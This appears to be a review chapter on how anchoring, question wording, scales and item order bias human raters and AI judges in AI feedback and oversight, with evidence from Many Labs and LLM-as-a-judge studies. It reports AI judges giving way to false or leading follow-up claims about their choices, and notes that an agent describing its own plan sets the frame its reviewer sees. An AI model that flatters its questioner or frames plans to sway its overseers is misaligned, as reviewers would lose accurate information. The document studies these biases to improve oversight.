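Courts are a good place to check whether specialist reviewers resist anchors, because judges and juries turn evidence into numbers such as prison terms and damages, usually after hearing one side ask for a particular figure. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 2,177 legal professionals, counting 244 law students, and 6,372 laypeople. Judgments differed by d = 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and by d = 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one.

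In one series of experiments, participants including professional judges set longer sentences when a journalist or an IT student suggested a longer one, and even when the higher number was a prosecutor's demand that they knew to be random. But several of these experiments had fewer than 50 participants, and Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the average effects are probably overestimated. Results also vary a lot within the same profession. In experiments by Franck and colleagues on international arbitrators, the difference between responses to high and low anchors was d = 1.75 in one case and 0.03 in another.

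Expertise may reduce the effect somewhat. Bystranowski and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that it matters, and they cite an earlier meta-analysis of negotiations in which professionals were less affected than others, but not significantly so. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the large meta-analysis, lists knowledge among the things that weaken anchoring. That fits the Many Labs results, where estimates of the distance between two famous American cities moved least. Knowing the answer helps, but being a professional is less clearly useful when the question has no known answer, as is usual when someone scores an essay or a piece of advice from an AI system.

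Developers also cannot pick out the raters who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchoring questions. If some people were generally more susceptible, those who stayed close to the anchor on one question would tend to do so on the next, but the average correlation between questions was only 0.13. A test with six such questions, the typical number, would have a reliability of about 0.46, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Adding questions should in principle help, but in the few studies with respectable reliability, the scores mostly reflected a general tendency to give large numbers. Anchoring can thus have a huge effect on average and still be useless for ranking individuals. It may affect nearly everyone alike, or it may depend on what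 each person knows about each question.

### When a rater sees an earlier score

An earlier score for the same answer meets both conditions under which anchoring is strong. Raters might see one when they audit a colleague's work, when a developer asks them to confirm an AI judge's rating, or when a slider is preset to a suggested value. The experiments above concerned rivers, prices and prison terms, so the size of the effect on ratings of AI answers remains to be measured. Sentencing is perhaps the closest match, since a judge in court also has to turn a long text into a number with no known correct answer.

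Even moderate anchoring would make ratings less accurate while making raters agree more. Suppose two raters score an answer independently, each with a typical chance error of 15 points out of 100. Their scores typically differ by about 21 points, and their average has a typical error of 10.6. Now suppose the second rater sees the first score and moves 40% of the way towards it, which is within the range of the shifts in Many Labs. The typical difference shrinks to 13 points, so a developer who monitors agreement will think the ratings have improved. But the average now has a typical error of 11.4, because it counts the first rater's error more heavily. If the first score comes from an AI judge that scores 10 points too high, the human's score will be 4 points too high as a result.

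The earlier score may of course be the better one. A novice who moves towards an expert's rating will usually become more accurate. In that case the developer could just use the expert's score, and should not count the novice's as a separate confirmation. (Whether people accept an AI system's recommended answer, as opposed to its number, is a question for the section on deference.)

### AI judges shown an earlier score

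AI judges often see old scores by accident. For example, a system that rewrites an answer until it passes may leave the last verdict in the text it sends to the judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such scores on eight models, using 20 fixed answers spread over summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the baseline condition they saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In the second they were also told that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. With 100 repeats at each of four randomness settings, the study ran 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 were usable.

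| AI judge | Change in score | d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

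The table compares the third condition with the baseline. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, though for two of them the drop was tiny, and the rises in pass rate in the last two rows could be due to chance. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest d, but its pass rate fell by only 3 points. Its scores vary so little that a shift of a quarter of a point produces a large d. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores shifted more, which would have failed many answers that otherwise passed. All of these models are well behind the best judges of late 2026, so the numbers will not apply to current systems.

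It is less clear that the models anchored as people do. The third condition added an attempt number along with the score, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score. All the earlier scores were also failing ones, so a judge would give lower scores whether it moved towards the number it had seen or became stricter with any previously failed work. Only a test with high earlier scores could distinguish the two. Kapetanovic and colleagues did vary the number within the failing range. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 when it learned that the text was a revision, and about 4.36 with the full block. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made practically no difference to the probabilities it assigned to a 4 or a 5, which looks more like strictness than anchoring. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's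 own score by about 0.27, as anchoring would predict.

Re-checking a label loses much of its value if the second judge can see the first verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 items from a system that checks marketing messages against the rules, with correct labels supplied by people. The system's original classifier had mislabelled 222 of these. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when it also saw the old, wrong label. On the other 219 messages, showing it a randomly chosen wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

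The judge can also see an earlier score in an example. Developers sometimes include a scored reference answer to show what the scale means, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies that score as itself a source of bias.

### Defences

The best defence is to collect each score before the rater or AI judge has seen any other. The evidence comes from the comparison groups in the experiments above, who saw no number and so had no anchor to move towards. This is easy with AI judges, because a developer can make a fresh request for each evaluation and strip out old scores, attempt numbers and labels. With people, it means hiding colleagues' ratings and using sliders with no preset value.

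Some reviewers need to see earlier scores, such as a senior reviewer settling a disagreement. They can record their own score first, look at the others, and record a second score if the first now seems wrong. Psychologists who study advice use this sequence, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues point out that a person's own first estimate probably acts as a second anchor. The revised score will therefore be a compromise between the reviewer's first score and the scores they saw. Developers should keep both the first and revised scores, and use only the first when they need independent opinions.

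Warnings do not reliably prevent anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, but its score for a test summary still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking it to reason through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63. The instruction did work on marketing messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, where showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label no longer changed its overall accuracy. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each task before trusting it. Röseler and colleagues cite an earlier replication, also led by Röseler, in which forewarning people made no difference to anchoring.

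Meta-analyses disagree on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, but the meta-analysis of prices found no clear benefit. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports weaker effects where experimenters had tried a debiasing technique, but that category combines quite different methods.

Showing raters a second number to balance the first is risky. *Combined anchoring* (2021) reports an experiment in which 475 German law students read a criminal case with sentencing demands from both prosecution and defence. Both demands affected the sentences, whichever came first, and the pattern suggested that each had influenced different people. If raters behave the same way, showing them one high and one low score might leave the average about right but make individual ratings differ more. A developer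 with two earlier scores would do better to hide both.

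## Framing: how question wording and answer scales change ratings

Even when raters see no earlier score, the wording of the question and the choice of answer scale can influence their ratings. Psychologists call this framing, a term that covers describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses, changing a verb in the question, changing the range of the answer options, and changing the amount against which people judge a difference. The two Many Labs projects tested examples of each.

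| Problem | Difference between the groups | Original d | Replication d | Sites with a significant effect in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Lives saved or deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Speeches against democracy | "Allow" or "forbid" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Television viewing | Answer options with low or high hours | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Store discount | $5 off a cheap or an expensive item | 1.08 | 0.40 | 45% |
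| Custody case | Award or deny custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2% |

The first three rows come from the first Many Labs project and the other two from Many Labs 2. A typical site had only about 100 participants, so even a real effect of moderate size was often not statistically significant at a single site.

### Gains and losses

The classic test is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A country is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group reads that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Programme A, while Programme B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The outcomes are the same in both versions,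 and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet people tend to prefer the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Klein and colleagues gave the problem to 6,271 people and found a d of 0.60, about half the original effect. For a choice between two options, d can be calculated from the odds in each group, meaning the share who chose an option divided by the share who did not:

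d = ln(OR) × √3/π

Here OR is the odds of choosing the gamble in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 37% of one group and 63% of the other choose the gamble, the odds are 0.59 and 1.70, OR is 2.9, and d is about 0.6. The original d of 1.13 would correspond to about 26% and 74%. Even with a d of 0.6, roughly a quarter of participants would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

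The effect varied no more between the 36 sites than chance would predict (I² was practically zero). But all the sites used the same story, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other situations. The closest match in AI oversight is probably a reviewer deciding whether to approve an AI agent's plan. If the agent writes the description of the plan, it also determines the frame. A reviewer who reads that a repair will recover 200 of 600 damaged files may accept it, while one who reads that it will lose 400 may prefer a riskier attempt to recover them all. Neither Many Labs project tested such decisions.

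### Verbs and answer scales

In 1941 Rugg reported that 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it are much the same policy, so the change of verb appeared to shift opinion by 16 percentage points.

Designers should not rely on the replication's d of 1.96, which would make this one of the largest effects in the project. Klein and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 3,089 for 6,292 people, which implies a gap of about 70 percentage points between the groups. For the verb alone to cause that gap, about 85% of people would have to refuse to allow the speeches while only 15% would forbid them. Comparing the raw "yes" and "no" answers could give the same statistic even if wording had no effect, because a consistent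 supporter of free speech says yes to "allow" and no to "forbid". The original d of 0.65 in their table also looks too high, since 62% and 46% give about 0.36 by the formula above. Rugg's 16 points is a safer guide to the effect's size, although it comes from one old survey.

The evidence on answer scales is much clearer. In Schwarz and colleagues' television experiment, the low scale ran from half an hour a day or less to more than two and a half hours, and the high scale ran from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. People could therefore report watching more than two and a half hours on either scale. The replication's d of 0.49 corresponds to, for example, 39% of people reporting this on the low scale and 61% on the high one. Few people know exactly how much they watch, so they seem to take the middle of the scale as typical and place themselves around it.

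A rating form that asks how many factual errors an answer contains could cause the same problem. If the options are "0", "1", "2" and "more than 2", a rater who has noticed a few doubtful claims may choose "1". If the options run from "up to 2" to "more than 8", the same rater may choose one in the middle. The effect would presumably be weaker if raters marked each error in the text, because they could count instead of estimating.

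### Discounts and custody cases

In Tversky and Kahneman's store problem, a shopper is about to buy one item for $15 and another for $125. Another branch, 20 minutes away, sells one of them for $5 less. When the discount was on the $15 item, 68% of people said they would make the trip, but only 29% said so when it was on the $125 item. The saving, the journey and the total bill were the same in both cases, so people seem to have judged the $5 against the price of the item.

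Klein and colleagues updated the prices, changed the items to a ceramic vase and a wall hanging, and gave the problem to 7,228 people. This time, 49% said they would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the discount on the expensive one. The gap fell from 39 points to 17, but no site found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Raters might similarly judge a false sentence more harshly in a five-sentence answer than in a fifty-sentence one, even if it would mislead the user just as badly. This is extrapolated from shopping decisions, but a developer could test it by placing the same error in answers of different lengths.

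A related finding, from Shafir's 1993 custody problem, did not replicate. Participants acted as jurors deciding between two parents, one average in all respects and the other with both stronger advantages and stronger disadvantages. Some participants decided which parent to award custody to, and others decided which parent to deny it to. In the first group, 64% awarded custody to the more extreme parent, and in the second, 55% denied it to that parent. If the wording made no difference, these figures would add up to 100%, but they came to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and the extreme parent had more of both.

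In Many Labs 2, with 7,901 participants, the figures were 45.5% and 47.6%. These add up to 93%, which Klein and colleagues reported as a small effect in the opposite direction to the original. At 19% of the sites, the reversal was significant on its own. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's choosing and rejecting problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results similar to the originals, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect, for an overall d of −0.01.

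Shafir himself disputes what these failures mean. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, found that several of the original descriptions had changed valence over three decades, so that something once attractive might no longer be. They updated the descriptions and reported that the new versions fully reproduced the 1993 findings. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, stood by their count of two successes in eight and favoured a different explanation, that people weigh differences between options more heavily when choosing than when rejecting.

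Shafir and Cheek have a stronger case than most researchers who defend an effect after a failed replication, because they tested their objection with an experiment. But if they are right, the effect depends on exactly how people currently value each feature of the options. A developer with thousands of pairs of AI answers could not predict whether asking "which is worse?" instead of "which is better?" would change which answer is favoured, or in which direction. Developers should still avoid mixing the two questions in one dataset.

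### Whether framing is an error

On the traditional view, anyone who would choose the certain programme in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other has contradictory preferences, because the outcomes are identical. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, avoiding risk when the changes are gains but accepting it when they are losses.

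Critics of this view reply that the two versions are equivalent only if people read them very literally. Each version leaves out what happens to some of the people. Someone who reads "Program A will save 200 people" may suppose that some of the other 400 will survive too, while someone who reads "400 people will die" may doubt that the other 200 are all safe. On that reading, Program A is better in the first version, so it makes sense to prefer it there.

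Respondents can also draw information from a question's wording and answer scale. "Forbid" suggests an active ban with penalties, so a person can oppose a ban without wanting the government to endorse the speeches by allowing them. People who cannot remember how much television they watch may reasonably assume that the survey's designers centred the scale on the typical viewer. Similarly, people in the anchoring experiments may have taken a bound on the height of Everest as a hint.

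The store problem is harder to explain this way. Both groups know both prices, the saving and the length of the journey, so they have little left to infer. So some framing effects are probably inconsistencies in what people value, while others come from sensible guesses about what the question means.

Ratings can mislead a developer in either case. If the developer picked a scale's range arbitrarily, raters who treat the range as a hint will be wrong even though their reasoning is sound. But the explanation affects which remedy is likely to work. If raters are filling gaps in a description, a complete description ("200 of the 600 will live and 400 will die") should remove much of the effect. If they judge everything against a reference point, a complete description may not be enough, and the developer would have to collect answers under both wordings.

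### Inconsistent ratings of AI prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in real ratings of AI conversations and prompts. They argue that developers should check whether a rating reflects a preference before combining it with others. They propose testing whether a rater gives an item the same score at different times, scores equivalent wordings alike, is unaffected by order, and takes a coherent position across related items. They then sort ratings into four categories, each to be handled differently.

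| Category | Typical sign | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Widely different scores for the same routine reply | Exclude or give less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Scores that change between equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement error | A high score for an obvious failure, such as a reply that just repeats the prompt | Fix the form or screen the raters |
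| Genuine preference | Similar scores across times and wordings | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the categories on 44 cases from PRISM in which one rater had scored the same reply differently by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a measurement error and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of the content, and they acknowledge that a rater with no opinion and one with an unstable opinion can produce identical scores. Raters can also be consistent without understanding the question as intended, since one may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

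Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence on framing comes from the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which include three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Some of those differences would have appeared without any change of wording, as the PRISM cases show. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the 16.7% can't be read as the rate at which wording changes a judgment.

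The averages for each pair are more informative, because random differences should mostly cancel out.

| Pair | Average for each prompt | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters gave the two app prompts very different scores, but the averages were almost the same, so there is little sign that the wording pushed raters in one direction. Ratings did shift by 15 points between the reactor prompts, one of which asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers regard these as the same dangerous request, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. However, "maximize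 power output" sounds more like a legitimate aim than "ignoring alarms", so a rater could reasonably infer different intentions. One researcher alone decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how common such shifts are.

In a follow-up survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues tested two pairs of harm prompts and found a significant difference for one pair. In both studies, they mainly reworded the prompts that people rated. The classic experiments reworded the question participants were asked, which is the part a developer controls.

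Their best-known result, that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, is even less direct evidence of framing. For this analysis they grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

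A value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much across prompts on one theme as across random prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences may count as inconsistent. The ratio also doesn't measure the effect of question wording, because the wording isn't changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, but the headline figure of 18.6% seems to add the two counts. Either way, the choice of raters for a small panel can change whether a prompt counts as harmful, which is a good reason to examine raters'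 consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

### Raters who miss a swapped choice

If many preferences form only when someone asks for them, raters might not remember them well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for another option and asks why they chose it. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better.

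Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people detected 13% of swaps during the task. In 21% of the swapped trials, participants justified their supposed choice with details from the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, their reasons matched the answer they had actually chosen, so they had kept some memory of it without reporting the swap. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match either answer. Wu used language models to sort the explanations and checked the results by hand.

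The swaps were hard to notice because the second page did not show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been on the left or right. The participants may also have had little at stake in choosing between unfamiliar answers. They agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

More importantly, each swap came after the rater had chosen, so the original choice may have been sound. The result therefore does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu also did not vary the question wording, so the result does not measure framing. It does suggest that asking raters to explain or confirm a choice is a weak check on whether the system recorded it correctly.

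Wu's experiments on reward models did not use the participants' choices. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were reversed for one model, and 33% for the other. This damage hardly showed in accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model picks the preferred answer. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

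The result most relevant to framing is that the damage from wrong labels depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels on which the two answers' scores were closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A change in wording is most likely to alter close choices, so the errors it causes could do more damage than the same number of random errors. However, Wu did not test labels changed by wording, and both reward models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

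Wu also tested fifteen AI judges by calmly and falsely telling each one that it had preferred the answer it rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the follow-up correctly named the judge's choice but added that the other answer was much better, the median judge gave way 91% of the time. All fifteen are well behind the models of late 2026, but a developer who asks an AI judge follow-up questions should still keep hints about the expected answer out of them.

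### Defences

The simplest precaution is to ask every rater the same question about every answer. Much of the wording's effect should then cancel out when raters choose between two answers. For scores that developers compare with a fixed cut-off, such as harm ratings, the form should also define the points on the scale so that raters don't have to infer a typical score from the scale's range.

A developer can measure the effect of a question's wording by randomly giving raters one of two parallel versions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, for example, asking some raters how harmful a prompt is and others how dangerous it is. Comparing "Is the answer accurate?" with "Is the answer accurate and complete?" would not be a fair test, because the second question adds a requirement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using parallel versions for 10% to 15% of items. This needs no extra ratings if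 each rater sees only one version.

Such a test needs to cover many answers. Suppose five raters score an answer under each wording, with a typical chance error of 15 points. The difference between the two averages then has a margin of error of about 19 points, too wide to be useful. Over 500 answers, the margin for the average difference falls below one point if the errors are independent. Developers can therefore learn whether one wording generally produces higher scores than another, even when they can't tell which answers it affects.

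Repeating identical items provides the baseline that PluriHarms lacked. If 15% of scores change by more than 30 points when raters see an identical item again, and 17% change that much when the wording differs, the wording accounts for only about two percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their scores. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. In their example, a 5% repetition rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

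Raters should also be able to say that they have no preference or cannot judge. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding a "don't know" option to ordinary surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people otherwise invent an opinion. The option would also remove some forced labels on close pairs, where Wu found that errors do the most damage. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether offering this option produces a better reward model, and raters could use it to avoid difficult comparisons. Developers should not penalize its use, but they should track it by item and by rater. If many raters can't judge the same item, the question or the item is probably unclear. If one rater skips items that others find easy, the developer should look at that rater's work.

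## Order and contrast: how neighbouring items change a judgment

Even with the same question and scale, raters may score an answer differently depending on what they saw before or beside it. People often call any such shift a contrast effect, as when a decent answer looks poor after an excellent one, but the term covers several mechanisms. The Many Labs projects tested five effects of this general kind and got very different results.

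| Effect | Difference between the groups | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-whole question order | A specific question comes before or after a general one | q = 0.48 | q = −0.07 |
| Order within a pair | The better-known of two countries comes first or second | d = 0.48 | d = 0.01 |
| Reciprocity | A question about the other side comes before or after one about one's own | d = 0.16 | d = 0.30 |
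| Less is better | A gift is expensive or cheap for its category | d = 0.69 | d = 0.78 |
| Retrospective gambler's fallacy | A dice roll looks rare or ordinary | d = 0.69 | d = 0.61 |

### Questions that come earlier

In 1991 Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers had a correlation of 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. Their explanation was that people who had just thought about their relationship used it to judge their whole life. The q in the table measures the difference between two correlations:

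q = artanh(r₁) − artanh(r₂)

The function artanh stretches the scale near 1, where a small rise in a correlation means a large change in how closely two things are related.

Klein and colleagues put both questions to 7,460 people in Many Labs 2. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the 1991 result. The original participants had answered nothing else beforehand, so Klein and colleagues also looked at the 470 people who got these questions at the start of their session. Among them the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. Rating forms often ask about accuracy or style before overall quality. The replication gives developers little reason to worry that this order makes the overall score depend too heavily on whatever came just before it, as the 1991 result would suggest.

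An older question-order effect did replicate. In 1950 Hyman and Sheatsley found that Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the country if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with North Korea as the other country and found an effect of d = 0.30 among 6,276 people. People probably want to be consistent, so after demanding access for their own side's reporters, they find it awkward to refuse the other side's.

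Overlapping questions can affect each other in annotation work too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. Perhaps annotators who had already marked a tweet as offensive felt less need to condemn it again. By contrast, the order of unrelated tasks hardly mattered in either Many Labs project, even though participants did about a dozen in one sitting. A developer should therefore fix or shuffle the order of questions that overlap in meaning, but needn't worry much about the order of the rest.

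### Judging an item alone or beside another

Hsee's less-is-better effect is among the sturdier findings in Many Labs 2. Participants imagined receiving a goodbye gift from a friend. One group imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and the other a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Klein and colleagues adjusted the amounts for inflation and converted them into local currency where necessary. Across 7,646 participants, the friend's average generosity rating was 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat, although the scarf cost less. The effect was significant at 89% of the sites.

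Most people don't have a firm idea of how generous a $45 gift is, but they can see that $45 buys nearly the best scarf in the shop and $55 buys nearly the cheapest coat. So they judge each gift by how it ranks within its own category.

A rater who scores one AI answer at a time probably does something similar. A perfect reply to a request for a synonym may get 95 and a decent attempt at a hard legal question 65, though the second is more useful to the user. This does no harm when developers compare answers to the same prompt. It could mislead them if they compare average scores across different kinds of task, or train on raw scores as if 80 meant the same thing for every task.

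Showing both items together seems the obvious remedy, and it worked in Hsee's experiments. In one, people who saw only 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup offered more than people who saw only 8 ounces in a large, partly empty cup. People who saw both servings offered more for the 8 ounces. Vonasch and colleagues mostly reproduced this reversal in a 2023 replication of several of Hsee's studies.

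Joint evaluation makes differences between the options easier to see, which helps if those differences matter, as the amount of ice cream does. That doesn't necessarily make it more accurate in general. In 2004, Hsee and Zhang described distinction bias, in which people comparing two options side by side give weight to small differences they would never notice when living with either one.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of AI feedback, compared ratings of single answers with rankings of the same answers and found that the two methods gave contradictory preferences for about 60% of the data. Many of the conflicts involve ties, since human raters judged two answers equal in 40.8% of cases when scoring them singly and 30.9% when ranking them. Two unrelated methods with that many ties would conflict about two thirds of the time, so 60% is high. The methods agreed more often when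 the separate scores clearly favoured one answer. These results don't show which method was right.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested that question more directly, though only with AI judges. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each separately. The researchers also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

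Separate scoring may do better partly because it is less sensitive, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss real differences. All four judges are also old. Still, the experiment shows that side-by-side comparison does not eliminate contrast effects. Judges instead compare an item with its neighbour rather than its category, and a more confident tone may then decide the outcome.

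### The decoy effect

Adding a third option can change the choice between two others. Suppose a rater is torn between a short, clear answer and a long, thorough one, and a developer adds a third that is as long as the thorough one but slightly less accurate. The third answer should not affect the choice between the first two. But it may make the thorough answer look better, because the thorough answer is plainly better than the third, while the short answer is clearer than the third but less detailed. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this pattern in 1982 with choices between consumer products, and it is a standard example of the context effects that Voudouris and colleagues list as a threat to feedback data.

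Neither Many Labs project tested the decoy effect, and its record elsewhere is mixed. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that it appears when experimenters describe options with a few numbers, such as a price and a quality score, and usually disappears when people see pictures or experience the product. The same year, Yang and Lynn reported that only a small minority of their 91 attempts to produce it had succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that researchers should not expect the effect when people already have firm preferences or don't notice that one option beats the decoy. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett later found an effect of about zero in choices between real films.

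The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also implies that the effect should be rare among AI answers. Two answers of several hundred words differ in dozens of ways, and a rater will seldom see at a glance that one is better in every way. When a developer asks raters to choose between two answers, there is no third option to influence them. Developers who ask for rankings of four or more answers could check whether the preference between two of them changes with the others in the set, but this is a low priority.

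### Judgments made in sequence

Raters and reviewers work through long queues, so each item may influence how they judge the next. The casino dice experiment suggests one way this could happen, since people there apparently expected a rare roll to turn up only after many ordinary ones. This is a version of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens out over short runs. A reviewer with this belief who has just approved three applications may feel that a rejection is due.

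*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tests for the pattern in three kinds of real decision. US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous case, which implies that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. In a field experiment in India, the order of applications reversed up to about 9% of loan officers' decisions when their pay did not depend on accuracy.

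The same alternation could also arise if judges had a quota of approvals, learned from each case what a typical one looks like, or tried to treat both sides evenly. Chen and colleagues found these explanations less consistent with the data than the gambler's fallacy, but they could not completely rule out sequential contrast, in which a case looks weak because the last one was strong. Sequential contrast depends on the quality of the previous case rather than the decision made on it, as the gambler's fallacy does. The same defence works against both, so an oversight designer does not need to determine which is responsible.

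The effect was stronger among people who had less experience or who approved a moderate share of cases. It was also stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when incentives for accuracy were weak. Much paid comparison work has these features. If a developer shuffles which answer appears on the left, a rater should choose the left one about half the time, but after picking "left" four times in a row, the rater may start to look for a reason to pick "right". Developers can test for this with data they already have, because shuffling means the previous choice should not predict the next one. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect as large as the asylum judges'.

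Annotation studies confirm that the previous item affects how the next one is judged, but the direction varies. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three crowdsourced datasets that a poor item could either lower or raise the score of the next. Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 that order also affected labels for hate speech and offensive language. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. This matches a contrast effect, though it is only one person's impression. Since the shift can go either way, developers can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score.

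### Position bias in people

When a rater compares two answers, the simplest irrelevant detail is which one comes first. The evidence that order affects people's judgments is weaker than one might expect. Many Labs 2 had 3,549 people rate how similar pairs of countries were, and putting the better-known country first made no difference.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, human annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that annotators may remember the later answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Because the order was not randomized, the data cannot separate these explanations. The human labels in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) have a similar problem. Excluding ties, annotators chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except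 safety, but this could be because better models wrote more of the first answers.
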